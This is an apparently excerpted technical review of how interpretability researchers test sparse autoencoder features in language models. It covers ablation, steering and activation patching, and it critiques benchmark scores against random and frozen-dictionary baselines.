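A network might never use a feature, even one that reappears in every training run. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature inside a running model and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. They mostly do this by ablation or steering, which test different parts of the feature.

### Removing a feature and turning it up

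An SAE rebuilds an activation vector x imperfectly, so x is the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and an error e. To change feature i from its current activation f to a new value v, a researcher encodes x, replaces f with v, decodes the result and adds e back. The error and the other features' contributions stay as they were, which leaves

x_new = x + (v − f)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. If the researcher dropped the error, the model's output could change even with v equal to f, and this change would look like an effect of the feature.

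For example, suppose x = (3, 5) and dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), and the feature's current activation is 2 and its maximum on ordinary text is 5. Ablation sets v to 0 and gives (3, 5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.4). Clamping the feature at ten times its maximum sets v to 50 and gives (3, 5) + 48 × (0.6, 0.8) = (31.8, 43.4). The vector's length is 5.8 before either change, 3.8 after ablation and 53.8 after clamping.

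On text that doesn't activate the feature, f is zero, so ablation does nothing, while clamping adds 50dᵢ. The encoder doesn't affect that addition, so steering with an inactive feature tests only its decoder direction. Ablation also depends on the encoder, because it has an effect only when the feature is active.

Labels usually come from the inputs that activate a feature, so they describe its encoder. Successful steering shows that the decoder direction fits the label, but not that the model relies on the feature when it processes ordinary text.

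### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of steering in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, one of which responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

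When researchers clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code. Clamping it to a high value made the model report an error in correct code, and clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

The researchers had labelled these features from the text that activated them. They then turned up the bridge feature on text where it was inactive, and the error feature on code without a bug. The labels therefore predicted the effects correctly, and the effects showed that SAE directions could control a production model in recognizable ways.

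The demonstration didn't show how often such predictions succeed, because Templeton and colleagues had picked features with straightforward interpretations. Interesting results usually required setting a feature outside its normal range. The researchers typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The researchers suspect that a single feature must be set so far outside its normal range because related features would normally be active along with it.

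Steering also did not show how much Claude depends on these features in ordinary use. On two prompts, a feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of ablating it, so activation is a poor guide to how much the output depends on a feature. Attribution, which estimates a feature's effect without removing it, had a correlation of 0.81 with the ablation effect.

### Features that track input and features that drive output

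One reason for the mismatch is that some features mainly reflect what the model has just read, while others mainly affect what it writes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both roles in 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

They first applied the model's output matrix to each decoder direction, a technique called the logit lens. This gives the tokens that the direction would promote if no later layer changed it, and they kept the top 20. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For its output score, they turned the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the best-ranked token on the list.

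Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. Both scores were low in the next layers, and in the last third the initial pattern was reversed.

A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and turning it up produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

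If the "primary" feature's label means "write the word primary", the prediction was wrong, but if it means "the last word was primary", then "school" is a sensible continuation. Labels are often ambiguous in this way, so a researcher needs to state the expected change in the output before steering.

Arad and colleagues then used output scores to select features for steering. Without selection, a generated text of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. With only the features that scored above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Selecting features at random made no significant difference. Selecting by score also helped within the late layers alone, so layer depth alone does not explain the improvement.

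Some of this gain follows from the design, since the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same tokens. The result usefully shows that a quick test on one prompt predicts steering success on others, but it doesn't show that those tokens capture what a feature means.

According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Features with directions close to that of a linear probe for the behaviour tended to work about equally well, possibly because of feature splitting.

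### Features that match but never fire

Ablation is easiest to interpret when the true features are known. Bal (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026) built a small model that had to store 32 synthetic features in eight dimensions. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained several 128-feature SAEs on the model's activations, including a good one with four features active at a time and a deliberately poor one with 13.

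For each of the 22 stored features, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, presented the stored feature alone on 500 inputs, and checked whether its match became active. Matches that never became active were "causally inert", since ablating them could not change anything. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert, compared with 2 (9%) in the good SAE.

The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed a standard similarity threshold of 0.90. That can't be right, because on average only 11% of the stored features had a match that close in SAEs with these settings. Most of the 17 were already poor matches. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the computation, 18 of the 22 features had close matches in the poor SAE, and only three of these were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 had close matches and two were inert. The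 poor SAE's results changed so much between runs that neither of its figures is a reliable rate.

The inert matches in the second run all had the same cause. The small model had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair. For example, SAE feature 78 was always active when stored feature 1 was present and never active when its opposite, stored feature 8, was present. Bal's similarity measure ignored the sign, so feature 78 counted as a nearly perfect match for both. A measure that took the sign into account would have counted stored feature 8 as missing from the dictionary, so these inert matches are due as much to the matching rule as to the SAE.

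The two kinds of intervention also had different effects. Ablating feature 78 when only stored feature 8 was present changed nothing, because f was already zero. Clamping it to a negative value added a vector in the opposite direction, which raised the output for stored feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Monitoring feature 78 would therefore never have detected stored feature 8, although clamping it could have steered that feature's output very precisely.

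Bal also tested a published GPT-2 dictionary against 83 concepts. Only seven had a match, even at a lower similarity threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches was inert. Ablating a match typically affected the concept's own tokens 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts, compared with 134 times as much in the good synthetic SAE. But each concept's direction came from only eight prompts with the concept and eight without, so poor estimates of the directions may explain some of the difference.

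### Removing features for single words

In real models, features that respond to just one word offer a simpler test, because the word is the label. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features whose decoder direction closely matched one token's starting vector. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model calculates the token's probability. As a control, they ablated other features with similar average activations.

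The single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls in 178 of 208 layers:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features with little change in the token's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
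| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

A significant effect can still be small. Across all the models, ablating a feature for a number or digit lowered the token's logit by 0.52 on average, which cuts its odds by about 41% if the other logits stay the same. For ordinary nouns, the largest group, the average drop was 0.06, which cuts the odds by about 6%. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

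The measurement may understate what these features do, because it concerns the token the model predicts next, while the feature responds to the token the model has just read. A feature for "dog" might help the model predict "barked" without making a second "dog" more likely.

Differences between layers fit this explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit by 0.18 to 0.26, compared with 0.02 or less in the first quarter. Early ablations disturbed logit-lens predictions at later layers far more than late ablations did. An early feature can therefore strongly affect later processing while having little direct effect on its own word.

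The last column of the table shows how often the token's rank, as read by the logit lens at the same layer, stayed within about twice its original value after the ablation. The rank stayed within that range for nearly all LlamaScope features, so other parts of the same activation vector must also have carried the information. However, the LlamaScope dictionaries belong to different models from the other two families, so the difference between families may come from the models.

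Comparisons within a model are more informative than comparisons between models. Across 627 pairs of features that represented the same word in the same Gemma model, BatchTopK features had larger effects on later layers than GemmaScope features did. The two families use different activation functions, but a controlled test of those functions on 142 features found the opposite difference. Cho and colleagues conclude that other aspects of training are probably responsible. An ablation result for one dictionary's "dog" feature may therefore not hold for another's.

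### Effects that change with the context

Even within one dictionary, the same feature can have different effects on different inputs. The formula adds a multiple of one fixed vector, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to the result. Suppose adding this vector raises the inputs of two later neurons by 2 each. If those inputs start at 1 and −5, the ReLU outputs go from (1, 0) to (3, 0), so only the first neuron's output changes. If they start at −5 and 1, the outputs go from (0, 1) to (0, 3), so only the second neuron's output changes.

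Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how common this is in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and compared the resulting changes across all the model's output logits. They used the SAE's reconstruction both with and without the feature, to keep reconstruction error out of the comparison. They then checked whether each feature's effects pointed in one consistent direction.

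They first tested features involved in recalling which country a city is in, which might be expected to have consistent effects:

| SAE design | Features with enough data | Effects in one consistent direction | Effects within a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Most of the remaining features had effects that were too diffuse to classify or fitted none of the patterns that the researchers looked for.

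A second group of features was active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only three of these 239 had a consistent direction. As a group, however, they could be very important. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new example. Ablating nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This test kept the reconstruction error in place.

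The labels of the copying features could still be accurate. A feature that helps to copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a label such as "copies an earlier word" doesn't predict a fixed set of output tokens. The country features are more of a problem for steering, because their labels seem to imply one consistent effect.

That comparison is weak, though, because the selection method picked 12,900 ReLU features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them may have little to do with countries. The study also covers only one layer of one model. Its result is strong evidence against assuming that a feature has the same effect everywhere, but weaker evidence about how often a well-chosen feature would have a consistent effect.

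### Unusual activations and compensation

Changing a feature can also have a large, consistent effect that doesn't reflect what the model normally does. Suppose a later neuron's input is a feature's activation minus 20. If the feature never exceeds 5 on ordinary text, the neuron is always off on such text. Clamping the feature at 50 gives the neuron an input of 30, so it turns on and affects the output through a connection that the model never uses on ordinary text. The Golden Gate experiment also clamped its feature at ten times its normal maximum, so some of its effect could have arisen this way.

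Ablation can also underestimate a component's contribution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by Thomas McGrath and colleagues that later parts of a language model can become active when an earlier part is missing. Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit, and a backup component adds ReLU(2 − A). Normally the backup adds 0, so the total is 3. Without A, the backup adds 2, so the logit falls by only 1, even though A had supplied all 3.

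This differs from the redundancy in the LlamaScope features, which was already present in the layer where the ablation took place. Both can make an ablation look harmless, so a researcher has to compare activations in later layers with and without the ablation to tell them apart.

### Effects created by combining directions

Makelov and colleagues describe a subtler error in activation patching. Some researchers copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, hoping to find the direction that carries a particular variable.

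Copying part of a model's state from one input to another can change the output even when copying the whole state does not. For example, two units might have the values (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The first unit distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on later computation. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on both inputs. Copying the whole state from A to B gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. Copying only the part along v = (0.71, 0.71) changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This turns on the second unit, so the output changes as if v carried the difference between A and B.

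A transformer's MLP layers allow many such combinations. They have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues studied prompts in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying activity along it produces a desired change in the output. With this method they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they consider patching there less prone to this error.

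Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute the interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the layer can equally be described as containing two directions that both carry the variable but normally cancel out. In the example, copying along (0.71, −0.71) gives (0, −1), which has the opposite effect on the output.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this cancellation into a general test. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

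In a test on film reviews, intervening on a learned direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state did. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning such directions, has a standard training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. Training it instead to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess, and this result held across fourteen models.

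An SAE's loss ignores the effects of interventions, so training doesn't favour features with large effects. But a researcher could reintroduce that bias by searching thousands of features for the one with the largest effect. When a feature's new value comes from another real input, copying the whole state from that input gives a useful upper reference for the effect. This reference isn't available when a feature is clamped at ten times its maximum, because no known input produces that state.

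### How flexible can the mapping be?

DAS belongs to a wider approach called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task, maps each of its variables to part of the network's state, and swaps these parts between runs on different inputs. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. The usual score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

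*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Two of the assumptions are that each input produces a different hidden state and that every possible answer follows from at least one hidden state. A powerful enough mapping can then recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's answer, and select a hidden state that produces it. A perfect mapping of this kind therefore doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm, because the mapping can do the computation itself.

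The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments went further. Using nonlinear mappings, they got a perfect score on a naming task like the one above from language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after the model had been trained. Researchers who require linear mappings could miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, but without some restriction on the mappings, success reveals little about the network.

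Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a mapping exists, and they compare such a mapping to extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data, though their experiments used separate test examples.

Another reply, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), defends linearity. The paper argues that if a linear method can decode some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. It adds that, as of August 2025, there was no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. The circles for weekdays are consistent with this, since each lies in a two-dimensional subspace.

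Changing one learned feature is a linear intervention, so the theorem doesn't make the result uninformative. But this reasoning assumes that features are fixed directions. An intervention can't justify that assumption by itself, so researchers need separate evidence about how the network encodes information.

### Comparison with microstimulation

Newsome and colleagues also tested a prediction from recordings when they stimulated motion-selective cells in monkeys. In some respects, researchers can test such predictions better with learned features, because they know exactly which vector they add and can run the same input with and without it, changing nothing else. By contrast, an electrode activates an unknown group of cells, and a monkey's answers vary from trial to trial.

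In the monkey experiments, about half the sites had a significant effect, almost always in the predicted direction. The Golden Gate study doesn't report how often its interventions succeeded or failed. Arad and colleagues sampled features at random and found that about 60% had output scores below 0.01. That resembles the half of the monkey sites with no significant effect, but an output score only tests whether a feature promotes a list of tokens taken from its own decoder direction. It doesn't test a label based on what activates the feature.

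The interventions also differ in size. Newsome and colleagues could express the current's effect as a realistic change in the picture, with more of the dots moving together. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum has no known equivalent in text about the bridge. It also had a broader effect than the feature's label suggested, since it made the model claim to be the bridge. Stimulating face patches similarly distorted the perception of apples as well as faces.

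Context matters in both cases. Stimulating the motion area with current had little effect when the dots appeared outside the cells' receptive field, and stimulating face-selective tissue had the most effect when the cells would normally have been responding. Templeton and colleagues clamped their features at every token, whether or not the text was related to the label. Hoang and colleagues ablated features only where they were active, and still found that few had one consistent effect.

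Evidence about whether ordinary behaviour relies on particular neurons or features is incomplete. The monkeys recovered from small lesions in the motion area with practice. A model can't relearn the task during an ablation because its weights don't change, but backup components can compensate immediately. The single-token study is the broadest evidence here that removing a feature affects its own word, although the effect was slight for most nouns.

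In a closer equivalent of the monkey experiment, researchers would choose features at random and write down a prediction for each. They would then set each feature only to values it takes on real text, in contexts where its label is relevant, and count how often the output changed as predicted.

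## How can a real feature be told from a product of the training method?

An experiment like that would also need a baseline, because some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of features might pass by luck. Most studies judge whole dictionaries by a few standard scores. Since 2025, researchers have tried these scores on partly random dictionaries and on dictionaries from untrained networks, and several of the scores changed surprisingly little.

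### The standard scores

Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs x̄ scores 0. A high score shows that the SAE can compress activations into a few numbers per token, but a sparse code is only one possible reason for that. *StefanHex's Shortform* suggests that activations may simply fall into clusters. An ordinary clustering method, which amounts to an SAE with one active feature per token, might then do about as well. To check this, the post plots one alongside the SAEs.

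Automated description scores come from tests like the one in which Claude explained a feature and then used that explanation to predict the feature's activations. The scores measure whether a short description captures when a feature is active, but not whether the network uses the feature.

Sparse probing measures how well a few features match concepts that researchers have already named, such as a text's language or the profession of the person it describes. For each concept, researchers pick the k features that best separate examples with the concept from examples without it, often with k = 1 or 5. They then train a simple classifier on those features' activations. Guessing would score 0.5 when half the examples have the concept.

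The RAVEL test measures whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. Researchers encode the token "Paris" with the SAE, replace the activations of some features with their values for "Tokyo", and decode the result. A training step selects which features to replace. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still writes that people there speak French. The score averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves the other facts alone. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the target and always preserves the rest. The training step can also select many features, so a high score doesn't show that any single feature represents the country.

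### Loss recovered and lost compute

The remaining standard score concerns the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activations at one place with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. They then compare the result with the loss when zeros replace the activations:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

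*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that it is misleading to score an SAE by the share of loss it recovers relative to replacing the residual stream with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream destroys the model, so the denominator, the gap between the zeroed loss and the normal loss, is very large. In an example from the replies, the normal loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with zeros is 13. The SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe setback for a language model.

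Bushnaq prefers to measure an SAE by the compute needed to train a model that performs as well as the original does with the SAE inserted. Suppose the last tenfold increase in a model's training compute lowered its loss from 2.2 to 2.0, and that replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 13. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 then recovers 98% of the loss by the usual formula, but it cancels the benefit of 90% of the training compute.

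*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports the best-known real example, in which inserting a TopK SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq guessed that the figure for most other SAEs would be between 1% and 10%, but found it hard to convert most published results into this measure. Tracing a circuit would require inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could lower the figure further.

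Converting loss to compute requires a curve that relates the two. One replier points out that a good curve is usually hard to obtain, and another thinks that SAEs can be useful despite a large loss of compute. Still, the conversion changes how a score above 90% should be read. A model gets much of its performance from common, easy predictions, so a dictionary could miss a large share of the features and still recover most of the loss. Even perfect reconstruction would not show that a set of units is the right one, because, as Bushnaq notes, the network's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly.

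### The part that SAEs fail to rebuild

The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct might consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would find. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this by studying the error vector, x − x̂, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

The first test was to predict an SAE's error from its input x with a linear map. This should work if the SAE always misses the same directions. If its dictionary cannot represent a unit direction v but reconstructs everything else, the error is (v · x)v, which is linear in x. The best linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the squared length of the error was easier, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same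 tokens as smaller ones.

The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained features that the SAE had not yet learned. The rest of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, provided that the average number of active features didn't change. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind will never fully reconstruct the activations.

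The nonlinear part of the error also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the nonlinear part and another on the linear part. The first reconstructed its target less well, and its features were harder to interpret. A slower search for the best feature strengths reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a weak encoder explains little of it. Using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. These results fit the possibility that a network represents some things in a form other than sparse, fixed directions, but they don't identify that form.

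SAE errors seem more or less important depending on what they are compared with. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that these errors raised a model's loss more than random vectors of the same length did, which suggested that SAEs leave out something especially important. In two follow-up studies, researchers replaced the random vectors with ones pointing along the difference between two real activations, and the effect disappeared.

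### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers make this kind of comparison systematic by using a null model, a case with nothing learned to find. They run the whole method on it. If the score is just as high there, a high score is no evidence that the method has found something learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of each model with random parameters. One version was the model before training. In two others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One of these two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

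Another control kept the trained model's weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared, so no description of a feature should fit.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. The researchers then marked tokens in example texts, sometimes choosing tokens that activated the feature and sometimes others. A language model had to judge from the description which markings were right. The researchers scored the judgments by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

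In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, so the overlap depended on model size. Explained variance was also broadly similar between the trained and random versions.

An SAE trained on a random network can still find features that correctly describe its activations. The network receives text, and a given word starts from the same vector each time, so the activations carry information about which word the network has just received. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already present in the text, or may even add some, but they leave the cause open. Either way, the features don't reflect anything the network learned.

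The researchers did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. They used entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. It stayed lower in the random versions because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their shuffled one-layer model. But high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the meaningless control also had high entropy.

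According to a second-hand report in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, considered the results valid but thought that the method of generating descriptions partly explained them. That would make the finding more about the score than about SAEs, though it would still affect every study that relied on such a score.

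### A synthetic test with known features

Features from a random network at least describe the activations accurately. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE can score well with the wrong features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 features were active at a time, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

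In the simplest version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs instead of on each input, reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. The SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common.

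With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE that finds only those features can explain much of the variance. When all features are equally common, the SAE must instead be approximating the activations with wrong directions. Any 20 perpendicular directions capture, on average, 20% of the squared length of a random 100-dimensional vector, and an SAE does better because it can choose 20 suitable directions out of 3,200 for each input.

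The test is demanding because the artificial features are packed more tightly than those in the Gemma dictionaries. In the guarantee for sparse codes described earlier, k log(m/k) is about 102 here, for 100 dimensions, while for the Gemma dictionaries it was at most 1,740, for 2,304 dimensions. But TopK succeeded, so recovery was possible, at least when the features occurred equally often. The artificial features also occurred independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real networks to make the problem harder.

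### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. They made three kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
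- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If a score measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, these restrictions should lower it a lot. The restricted SAE scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, and its explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85.

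Each of these headline figures belongs to whichever restricted SAE did best on that score. No single one matched the trained SAE on everything, as the averages for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
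| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder's 0.554 on RAVEL is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing. Its probing score is much closer to that of the trained SAE, which is less surprising given that its encoder was free to learn. The frozen encoder's probing score is more striking, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute results like this to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features also had description scores above 0.7.

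The word "match" is too strong for the results as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on two SAE designs at three places in two models, with three training runs each. Out of 30 comparisons per metric, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for single-feature probing and 20 for RAVEL. With only three runs, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good.

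RAVEL could hardly have distinguished the fully trained SAEs from the baselines at two of the three layers. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.533 on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. If doing nothing scores 0.5, the trained SAE had almost no advantage over doing nothing at either layer.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most surprising scores. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction so close to its random start has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently.

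But training could still move a direction substantially toward a feature within this limit. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature f. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be strong evidence of learning. In general, a limit of τ allows a similarity of up to √(1 − τ²).

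Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and their results let us check whether this freedom matters. The last row is a frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random, like the starting directions of the others:

| Limit τ | Possible similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
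| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

RAVEL scores fell as the decoder was constrained more tightly. The first declines were within the variation between training runs, but the drop to 0.562 exceeded it. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore do well at editing because its decoder directions did learn something. Probing scores show no such trend, which makes sense because probing uses only the features' activations, not the decoder directions.

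Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, confirmed this in a different way. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature kept its activations but got another feature's direction. A further version had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active:

| Dictionary | Probing, five features | Description score | RAVEL |
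|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or description scores, so these scores can't support any claim about a feature's direction, including the claim that steering with it will work. The RAVEL score fell sharply, probably because a shuffled decoder no longer reconstructs the activations, which would disrupt the model's predictions whatever the SAE's features were. The fully random SAE did clearly worse than the original on all three scores, but its 0.744 on probing could look like a modest success if nobody reported the baseline.

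### What the random baselines prove

The comparisons show that a good score isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found a network's features, but they don't show that trained features are random. A trained dictionary and a restricted one could get the same score for different reasons. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not passing a verdict on SAEs.

Repeated training runs provide evidence beyond these scores. Half of the features in the GPT-2 TopK dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run, which would not have happened if their directions had stayed close to their independent random starting points.

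The scores also can't establish that an SAE has failed to recover the true features. TopK was by far the best design on artificial data, but on Gemma its restricted versions scored nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's advantage was therefore a product of the artificial setup. But if the scores can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them in Gemma.

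Chanin's audit partly supports sparse probing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. When the probe's target was a feature common enough for the dictionary to hold, single-feature probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones. Probing can therefore help rank dictionaries that differ a lot, but it was much less useful near the top of the scale. With 16 features per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check description scores or RAVEL this way because both require real text or a real model.

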